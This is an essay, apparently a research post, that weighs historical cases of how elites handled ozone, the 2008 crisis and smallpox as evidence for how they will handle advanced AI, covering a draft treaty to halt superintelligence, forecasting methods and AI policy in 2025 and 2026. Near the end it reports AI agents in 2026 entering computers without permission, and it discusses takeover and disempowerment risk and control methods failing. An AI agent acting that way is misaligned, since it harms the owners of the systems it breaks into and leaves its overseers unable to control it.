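Paul Christiano's hope that people can learn as they go depends on some methods failing early and without much harm, because a failure does help to distinguish between the two explanations. Some methods have already failed in this way. Scher and colleagues report that in 2025 users could still fairly easily get leading models to produce material that their developers had tried to block. They treat this as a sign that developers will not solve the harder problems in time, and failure at an easier problem is bad news. But it also gives some protection against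 the complacency Dai feared, since nobody who follows the field can think that the current methods always work. It would be worrying if the visible failures stopped, because a system with no faults and a system that hid them well would produce the same test results.

### When the first failure is final

In all three main cases, people started badly and fixed their mistakes later. If only the first attempt had counted, all three would have been failures.

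Governments may get only one attempt at controlling advanced AI. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people credit with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. If a treaty against superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, its chance of lasting thirty years would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. That would be a great success for an environmental treaty, but if a single failure kills everyone, it leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction.

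Irreversibility is the largest of these differences, but it applies to only part of the risk. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, engineered diseases, AI-assisted oppression and even wars that AI helped to start. In their view, the irreversible risk comes only from systems that could permanently disempower people. A smaller accident might also come first and serve as a warning.

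### Differences that may make AI easier

Elites' fear for their own lives, which was mostly absent from the ozone and smallpox cases, ought to help, but two heads of AI companies are building advanced AI despite warning of its dangers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk calls AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the two governments, so personal danger may influence heads of government, who can make agreements that bind their rivals, more than heads of companies, who mostly can't.

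The small number of producers is a more solid advantage. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines this work requires, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They also judge that a data centre with 100,000 top chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, although clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The foam makers who used CFC-11 despite the ban were far more scattered, and nobody exposed them for years. AI is easier to police for now, but China is building its own chip industry, and better training methods keep reducing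 the number of chips a developer needs.

Unlike some past threats, dangerous AI is already a familiar idea. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2013 post noted that climate campaigners had to convince the public that a threat existed, and Rowland and Molina had to start from a chemical reaction that almost nobody had heard of. By late 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. But many people know the idea from films, which may make a warning easier to understand and easier to dismiss. Familiarity probably shortens the first stage of persuasion but does little for the later ones. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

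Lastly, AI might help elites do better. It could check forecasts, summarise evidence for ministers or search inspection data for signs of cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and software that could monitor them all properly would be useful. AI companies also hope to have AI do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues object that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either systems that share their aims or a way to get honest work out of systems that don't. How much AI helps depends on whether it becomes good at checking other AI before it becomes dangerous, and we can't learn that from the past cases. Analysing camera footage and inspection records is a safer use, because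 people can verify what the software finds.

### Whether analogies can help at all

In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies for AI risk and make detailed arguments about AI instead, mainly because people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming and still attack you when it grows up. Barnett asked why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a badly behaved AI is possible, but it gives no reason to think that one is likely. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues more narrowly that AI's differences from dangerous biology are more important than its similarities. One reader replied that a difference matters only if it defeats the particular inference somebody is drawing.

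That reply helps with MIRI's question because MIRI's inference is about people. Its comparison of AI with CFCs only requires the officials who will deal with AI to resemble those who dealt with CFCs, and they will work in many of the same institutions under similar pressures. Barnett's examples are almost all about how AI systems will behave, so his criticism applies less directly to MIRI's method. He also allows that past examples can help to establish a base rate if somebody deliberately searches for all the relevant ones, without favouring those that suit a conclusion, a standard that MIRI's handful of cases does not meet.

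Critics of analogy also depend on precedent when they forecast what elites will do. Barnett, for example, expects oversight and regulation to increase dramatically as AI begins to have large effects. He calls his picture a straightforward extension of existing trends, but a trend in how governments respond to technology is a set of past cases. A commenter called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Scher and colleagues believe leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to act. This is very close to the first premise of the argument for hope, and the historical evidence for it is mixed. Since any such forecast draws on how people have behaved before, it is better to name the cases so that others can point out omissions.

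Profit, rivalry and personal danger change how elites are likely to behave, so a forecaster has to adjust what the past cases suggest. Irreversibility and control methods that stop working mainly raise the standard that elites must meet. An official who neglects unlikely disasters will probably neglect them whether or not they are reversible. Past cases can therefore still be good evidence about the official's habits, even if habits that were good enough to protect the ozone layer would be fatal with AI.

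### Designing a halt around the differences

Some recent treaty proposals are meant to allow for most of these differences. MIRI's own draft, by Scher and colleagues, would postpone superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially for decades. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also proposes holding off superintelligence.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and each of the two could veto its decisions. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Some models released by 2025 had already slightly exceeded that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, owners would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and place it in a monitored site. Sixteen of those chips cost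 about $500,000 in 2025.

Most of the draft's terms address a particular difficulty. People could still use existing AI and develop narrow tools, such as medical software, so they would keep part of the benefit. Each rival would carry out its own inspections, so neither would have to trust the other. In an emergency, a technical body could change the limits at once, but only for 30 days unless the two governments approved. The draft stops development early because a system that is dangerous merely to run would require much more intrusive controls than one developers have not yet trained.

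The draft also restricts research, because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or a hundredfold in about four years and two months. Sixteen H100 chips, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. After about four years of unrestricted research, that cluster could therefore produce in about a week what would take it two years today. A breakthrough could shorten that period without much warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

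The draft cites a precedent for nearly every article, and these are some of the main ones:

| Part of the draft | Precedent | Weakness as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical limit on training | The 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons | Instruments abroad can detect a large explosion, but not a training run |
| A limit below what already exists | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
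| Declared sites and inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 97 declared production plants | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Controls on equipment | CoCom, the Western system that limited exports to communist countries | A Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for submarine propellers |
| A ban in advance | The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons | It doesn't forbid testing them |
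| Limits on research | The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid the riskiest genetic experiments | It was voluntary, and governments soon relaxed the rules that followed |

Scher and colleagues use precedents only to show that such measures are feasible, and they base their case for effectiveness on arguments about AI. Even the feasibility claim is a little generous, because most of their list consists of agreements that governments reached. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and left nobody with atomic weapons. The Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep theirs until the controls were in place, and the plan failed. The plan resembles a halt to superintelligence more closely than a limit on warships does. Most of the arms treaties in the table also came after governments had built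 or used the weapons, while a treaty against superintelligence has to come before anyone builds it. The laser protocol and Asilomar did come early, but they required much smaller sacrifices.

The draft does have two features that Hoffman and colleagues associated with more effective treaties: strong enforcement and few negotiators. Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage or air strikes on data centres. The draft cites the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as an example. A government that misread the evidence could start a war by using these powers. Monitoring chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit this, but answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

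The hardest choice in the draft treaty is whether to keep or destroy existing AI chips. If governments destroyed them and closed the factories that make them, a country that abandoned the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others time to stop it. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips running because people want the AI services they provide and a harsher treaty would be harder to agree on. A country that left could then move quickly towards superintelligence, so the draft depends on the other members noticing and acting before it succeeds.

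## Turning the cases into a probability

The three score sheets fit into one table. "Easier" means the past problem was easier than AI in that respect. As before, weak incentives count as "harder".

| Feature | CFCs | 2008 crisis | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the threat | Somewhat easier | Similar | Much easier |
| Earlier experience | Somewhat easier | Much easier | Much easier |
| Kind of coordination | Easier, unless one careful AI project can protect everyone | Easier | Easier, with the same exception |
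| Work needed in advance | Probably easier | Easier | Easier |
| Personal incentives of elites | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Stakes | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Cost of giving the hazard up | Much easier | Probably easier | Much easier |
| Substitutes | Much easier | Much easier | Much easier |
| Number of producers | Similar for now | Harder for now | Harder for now |
| Visibility of harm | Easier after 1985 | Somewhat easier | Much easier |
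| Ease of verification | Easier | Easier | Easier for the disease, similar for laboratory stocks |
| **How elites performed** | Well, after a five-year stall | Badly at prevention, well in the emergency | Well, after years of neglect; badly on secret weapons |
| **Weight as evidence about AI** | Weak, hopeful | Moderate, discouraging | Very weak, hopeful |

None of the three problems was harder than AI overall, so the failure gets more weight than either success. The table also has no case in which elites had as much to fear personally as they would from AI if they believed in the danger, so we can't use it to test directly whether that fear would make them careful.

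### A worked example

A forecaster can turn these judgements into a probability with Bayes' rule. The numbers here are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

She starts at even odds that elites are generally competent at handling novel global risks. For each case, she estimates how likely the result was if elites are competent and how likely it was if they are not. She divides the first estimate by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then multiplies her odds by it.

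| Case | Chance of this result if elites are competent | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any case | | | | 50% |
| Success on ozone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Failure in finance | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Success on smallpox | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 46% |

The ozone ratio is low because CFCs were cheap to replace, so even poor decision-makers would probably have phased them out eventually. Smallpox was an even easier problem. For finance, she accepts that crashes are hard to foresee and gives competent elites a 40 percent chance of failing too.

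The three ratios multiply to about 0.86. Her odds go from 1:1 to 0.86:1, so her probability is 0.86/1.86, or about 46 percent. The order of the cases doesn't affect the result.

Suppose competent elites would handle AI well 60 percent of the time and others 30 percent, since competent elites could still fail and incompetent ones could get lucky. Before she looked at any history, her forecast for AI was 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30, or 45 percent. Now it is 0.46 × 60 + 0.54 × 30, or about 44 percent, so her research has lowered it by about one point.

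### What would move the forecast more

Part of the reason is that the cases nearly cancel out. The two successes together multiply her odds by 1.5, and the failure then cuts them by a little over two-fifths. The other part is that her view of elites has a limited effect on her AI forecast. Because 60 and 30 are only 30 points apart, each ten-point change in her probability that elites are competent changes the AI forecast by three points. Even if history convinced her completely either way, the forecast would stay between 30 and 60 percent.

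The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Elites are competent | Elites handle AI well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 44% |
| Judge the ozone case in 1984, when regulation had stalled | 24% | 37% |
| Replace smallpox eradication with the Soviet weapons programme | 39% | 42% |
| Start at 80% instead of 50% | 77% | 53% |
| Start at 20% instead of 50% | 18% | 35% |
| Add one success at a very hard problem | 77% | 53% |
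| Competent elites handle AI well 30% of the time, others 5% | 46% | 17% |

The 1984 row uses the same assumptions about ozone but counts the result as a failure, which has a 20 percent chance with competent elites and a 40 percent chance with others. The ratio drops from 1.33 to 0.5, so the choice of end date, which the case can't settle, matters more than everything the forecaster learned from the three cases combined.

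The weapons programme changes the probability less, because restraint on secret weapons is hard and most elites would fail at it. Its row uses a failure rate of 80 percent for competent elites and 95 percent for others.

A success at something that hard would be much stronger evidence, since on the same figures it multiplies the odds by four. The avoidance of nuclear war since 1945, which some people would cite as such a success, probably multiplies them by much less than that because, as with the Cuban missile crisis, peace alone is weak evidence of good judgement.

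The last row affects the final probability most, and the historical cases provide the least evidence about it. If the first serious failure with AI may be irreversible, or if control methods may stop working on stronger systems, then even competent elites will often fail. How often they fail depends mainly on the properties of AI. Someone with a month to improve this forecast should probably spend more of it studying those properties than adding a fourth historical case.

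### Counting one case several times

Multiplying the cases' likelihood ratios is valid only if the cases are independent of each other both when we assume elites are competent and when we assume they aren't. Elites' competence can affect every case, since that is what the forecaster is trying to estimate, but any other factor the cases share can violate this condition.

The changes to the ozone treaty in 1990, 1992 and 2016 are weaker evidence of competence than the original treaty, because once the treaty had its fund, its panels and its trade restrictions, later agreements were likely whoever was in charge. If each change had a 95 percent chance with competent elites and a 90 percent chance with others, given the earlier successes, it multiplies the odds of competence by only about 1.06, compared with 1.33 for the original treaty. Together with finance and smallpox, this puts the probability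 of competence at 50 percent. An optimist who counted all four agreements as successes worth 1.33 each would get 67 percent.

A pessimist can make the same mistake with the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the rating agencies, the IMF and the investment banks all failed. Counting these as five separate failures, alongside the two successes, would reduce the probability of competence to about 8 percent. But the failures weren't independent, because the institutions largely shared one mistaken belief about house prices, which many of their staff had learned from one another. The banks had made a similar error when they treated defaults within a pool of mortgages as more independent than they were.

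The correct calculation uses the probability of each new result *given the results already counted*. If the result was nearly certain whether or not elites will handle AI risk wisely, it adds almost no evidence, however impressive it looks.

### When a resemblance is not a base rate

A simpler method is to count two successes and one failure, which gives a base rate of 67 percent, but this treats smallpox and mortgages as draws from a single population that also includes AI. Even if that were right, three cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With two successes in three cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 9 to 99 percent.

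Base rates can work very well with closer cases. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school course with a small team in Israel. The team predicted it would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague about similar teams. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The colleague had many cases to draw on, all of them teams doing nearly the same job.

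Sinick's early dismissal of *The Limits to Growth* shows what can go wrong without such cases. After reading most of the book, he told Muehlhauser that his impression of it was now very different. The book made few strong claims and discussed substitution at length. It argued that even with unlimited resources, growing use would produce growing pollution, which would become extremely expensive to cut as the remaining amount approached zero. Sinick had used "authors under 31" as a reference class without any figures for how often such authors are wrong, even though the facts of the case were available and were better evidence.

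Dictators might be a better reference class for elites. MIRI suggested, among other further cases, looking at how often dictators lose power or their lives through unforced errors. There have been many dictators, and they have very strong personal incentives to avoid such errors, so a count would fill part of the gap in the combined table. The analogy to AI is limited, though, because coups are among the oldest dangers in politics and avoiding one requires no global coordination.

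### Arguing over reference classes

AI has no obvious reference class, so each side can propose one that suits it. *The Outside View isn't magic* calls this "reference class tennis", in which opponents argue over whether an example belongs in the class. A commenter on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* similarly complained that people in such cases search selectively for a class that supports their view.

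Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about this in 2005. Yudkowsky thought no past situation was similar enough to AI, because the method needs cases that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that comparisons can be useful without meeting that standard. One could collect all the events that somebody had called unprecedented, and see what fraction happened and when. Yudkowsky objected there that if the class isn't immediately obvious, an analyst can't make one up and call it an outside view.

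Hanson is right that imperfect cases can carry information, as the likelihood ratios for ozone and finance show. But his class would contain perpetual-motion machines as well as the atomic bomb, and any frequency calculated from it would depend heavily on how many cranks the collector included. Yudkowsky's objection is a strong reason not to quote that frequency as established, but a weaker reason not to use the class as one rough input among several.

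In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) made a serious attempt to collect reference classes, "or at least analogies", for the risk from superhuman AI. He thought nobody had done so before, largely because such a system is in a real sense unprecedented. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the lack of a reference class is a reason to keep such estimates out of public policy, though not out of academic work. The worked example above partly supports that position, since an official shouldn't treat 44 percent as a measurement. But officials have to decide how much to spend on AI safety anyway, and an explicit figure at least lets critics see which assumption they reject.

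The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks some of the confusion comes from the phrase "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he explains that it originally meant forecasting from the statistics of a reference class, a method with good evidence behind it. People now also use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class, although all of them benefit from that method's good reputation. He advises naming the specific method instead of saying "outside view". For the cases in this field, that name is usually "analogy", which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the likeness weaker.

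He also rejects the argument that people *must* use the outside view on AI because nobody has seen an AGI arrive. He replies that statistics would be much more useful if many AGIs had already arrived.

A critical reviewer agreed with much of this but thought a permanent ban on the phrase "outside view" went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody gives those words up. The reviewer preferred just to ask speakers what they mean, and had found that the slogan "taboo the outside view" tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because they distinguish reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. The milder advice is enough here, because "on the outside view, elites will cope" becomes much less persuasive once the speaker has to add "because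 they coped with refrigerants".

### Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Poor analogies have also misled leaders. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the 1965 American decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send in large numbers of ground troops. Green and Armstrong report that he concluded most early decisions in the war were based on forecasts from analogies.

President Johnson's advisers often thought of Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion of the South in 1950. They also thought of Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938. From Korea they inferred that intervention could work, but that China might enter the war if they went too far. Khong argues that these two lessons help explain why they chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over both withdrawal and an all-out attack. He argues that the advisers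 weren't only quoting history to defend what they had already decided, because they relied on it in private as well and the lessons of Korea fit the particular option they picked.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred the comparison with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo that listed real differences between France's position and America's and concluded that the analogy wasn't useful. But Ball had written a similar list of differences between Korea and Vietnam the previous October, noting that South Korea had a stable government, that its enemy had openly invaded, and that the United Nations had backed the war. His list did not change the policy. On Khong's account, people pick an analogy for its surface likeness and then discount evidence against it. The officials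 could find disanalogies, but they gave the most weight to those that counted against the comparison they didn't want.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. Then they should write down how the current situation resembles and differs from each analogy that comes to mind.

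One of the book's cases is the 1976 swine flu programme, which rested on a comparison with 1918. A column of differences would have included the antibiotics doctors now had for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many victims in 1918, and the lack of any observed spread of the new virus beyond one army base. These differences would not have proved the vaccine unnecessary, but they would have made it harder to avoid discussing whether to stockpile it and wait.

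The score sheets are a version of this procedure with a column for direction added.

### Whether analogies improve forecasts

Neustadt and May gave sensible advice but did not test it. Green and Armstrong searched for studies of how accurate forecasts by analogy are and found almost none, so they ran their own. They suspected that people usually stop at the first analogy that supports what they already think. American regulators, for example, approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with the British port of Milford Haven. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

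The experiment used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand government support, and in another, two countries had moved troops to their border in a dispute over a dam. Experts predicted the outcome of a conflict from a list of three to six possibilities. Some just gave their judgement. Others described as many similar cases as they could, listed how each was like and unlike the conflict, rated its similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one on the list. The researchers took the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

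| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same main results. They are encouraging but not very secure. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and people willing to complete the longer questionnaire may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers also put experts who couldn't think of any analogy in the unaided group, so the analogy group contained only people who knew of a comparable case. The 60 percent figure comes from just 23 forecasts.

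Experts who could think of more analogies did better, but accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent when the researchers pooled all the analogies instead of using each expert's closest one. It therefore seems best to search widely and then rely on the closest match. For MIRI that was probably the financial crisis, so the experiment's rule would simply forecast failure. That is much cruder than the worked example, and the closest match is less informative when all the cases differ this much from AI.

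After the experts had listed their analogies, the researchers also asked for their own forecasts. In 22 cases the forecast contradicted the expert's analogies. Those forecasts were right only 25 percent of the time, while following the analogies would have been right 45 percent of the time. A forecaster who gets 44 percent from the table should therefore be wary of announcing 80 percent on instinct.

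Direct experience also seemed to help. Accuracy was 49 percent when the experts drew analogies from their own lives or the lives of people close to them, and 37 percent when they knew the cases second-hand. Years of work in conflict management did not help. A project like MIRI's might therefore learn more from former regulators and treaty negotiators than from one researcher reading a book about each case.

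A later test of structured analogies found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes in a European country, one of which subsidised laptops for students. A looser version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4 percent over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's, improved it by 27 percent. The largest improvement, 54.4 percent, came from a discussion group that shared its analogies, but this was a single group of five. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, so it is still unclear whether collaboration helps.

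Structure also can't make up for a badly described problem. When Green and Armstrong applied their method to what they called the global warming alarm movement, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general idea but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" (Gelman 2013, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*). Someone who describes the subject as an alarm will collect other alarms, while someone who describes it as a gas building up in the atmosphere will think of CFCs. The description therefore settles the reference class before anyone rates a case.

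The most extensive evidence on expert forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers 284 specialists who made predictions about politics and economics over nearly two decades. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. According to Sinick's notes for Muehlhauser on a book by the statistician Nate Silver, averaging several experts' forecasts improves on the typical expert by about 15 to 20 percent. For the worked example, that suggests asking several people, preferably ones who disagree about AI, to estimate the likelihoods separately and then averaging their answers.

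Tetlock also found that accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead, which is discouraging for anyone using the history of smallpox to forecast AGI. *Improving judgments of existential risk* draws a useful lesson from this objection instead of treating it as fatal. Based on earlier forecasting tournaments, it expects the most valuable forecasters to be those who revise short-range estimates well and in time to guide smaller decisions, rather than long-range visionaries. A forecaster who starts at 44 percent can apply this by writing down what competent and incompetent elites would each be likely to do about AI in the next year, then updating on what elites actually do.

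## Checking each analogy's predictions against the record on AI

By December 2026, governments and companies had done enough about advanced AI for a forecaster to check each past case's predictions against what they did. Ideally, she would have written down those predictions before seeing the record, because almost any response can seem to resemble the ozone case or the mortgage case in hindsight. She can no longer do that, but she can still derive each prediction from whatever explained the past outcome.

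### What each case leads one to expect

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont endorsed international limits in between. If AI follows the same course, visible harm will bring binding rules within a few years, and the leading companies will come to support them. Governments also banned CFCs in spray cans long before they restricted them in refrigerators, because sprays were cheap to replace. On that pattern, the first AI rules would cover inexpensive measures such as testing and reporting, and limits on how capable a system may be would come much later, if at all.

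Before 2008, officials overrode Born when she raised questions about derivatives, and they trusted banks to police themselves. Congress regulated derivatives only after the crash. If AI follows the same pattern, officials will override insiders' warnings, let companies police themselves, and take serious action only after a serious loss.

In the smallpox case, two hostile governments supplied vaccine to a campaign that helped them both, while one of them secretly broke a treaty on germ weapons. A forecaster reasoning from this case would expect the United States and China to cooperate on measures that benefit both, and would expect cheating on any promise that is hard to check and requires giving up an advantage.

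Rules followed visible harm in both the ozone and financial cases, so a new law after an AI accident would do little to show which comparison is better. The amount of harm that came before the law would be more informative, because the ozone negotiators acted before anyone had proved what caused the hole, while Congress acted after a worldwide recession.

### Binding rules and the companies' support for them

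In 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) repeatedly entered computers without permission, most famously those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If July 2026 corresponds to the discovery of the ozone hole, a binding treaty would be due around November 2028, so the main ozone prediction cannot be judged yet.

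Some binding rules were already in place. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. A California law from September 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Illinois has passed legislation too.

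Lawmakers passed the European, Californian and New York rules in response to warnings, before the 2026 incidents, which is better than the ozone case would suggest. But the state laws resemble the Vienna Convention of 1985 more than the Montreal Protocol, because they produce information and leave companies free to build what they like. That fits the expectation that less burdensome measures come first.

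The American federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now his administration's term for AI). A new interagency Super Intelligence Force was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Binding regulation would considerably strengthen the ozone comparison.

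At least one leading AI company supported rules sooner than DuPont did. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that the right place to start was a law requiring every frontier AI company to be open about its safety practices. Amodei was asking for this law when the federal government showed little sign of wanting it, whereas DuPont backed limits only once it feared American regulation.

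A transparency law would change little for Anthropic, however, since it already publishes much of what such a law would require. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His suspicion about AI companies matches the cynical explanation of DuPont's conversion.

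Two later moves by Anthropic are more revealing. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development from its safety policy, and in September Amodei called for AI development to slow down. A company that expects its rivals to keep going could sensibly do both, because it would fall behind if it paused alone but not if everyone slowed down. DuPont similarly worried about American rules that didn't apply to European firms. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown that probably won't happen. Under either reading, Anthropic is unlikely to accept large sacrifices until its competitors have to accept them too, and only governments can require that.

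### Warnings and self-policing

Insiders have warned about AI more openly than almost anyone in finance did before 2008. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage without quick, intelligent intervention. AI company staff followed in July with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

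Policy specialists had made a similar complaint. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry, universities and security institutions met in the United States Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panellists thought the government lacked the capacity to respond to much more general and autonomous systems, that its efforts were fragmented and mostly concerned with present uses of AI, and that it had no robust contingency plans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the event and helped organise it, so the guests may have been more worried than a random group of officials.

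Washington has overridden some of this. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is similar to what Congress did to Born's agency. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, though he admitted that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). The comparison with derivatives is not exact, because Congress gave that industry its exemption in 2000, whereas the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws.

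The expectation that firms would police themselves has come true almost literally, since Trump himself described the September accord as "self-policing". It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses both.
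4. An independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that its controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

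Each company hires its own auditor, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The companies could reduce this problem by publishing the audits, which would put the auditor's reputation at risk as well.

On the other hand, the FTC is acting quite differently from the financial regulators of the early 2000s. It is investigating whether leading AI companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC might even give the accord some force, since it could treat a company as deceptive for advertising its audits and then neglecting them.

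The hardest case to judge inside the companies is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear. The three say they had raised concerns about new designs that would make AI systems harder to understand and control, and that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

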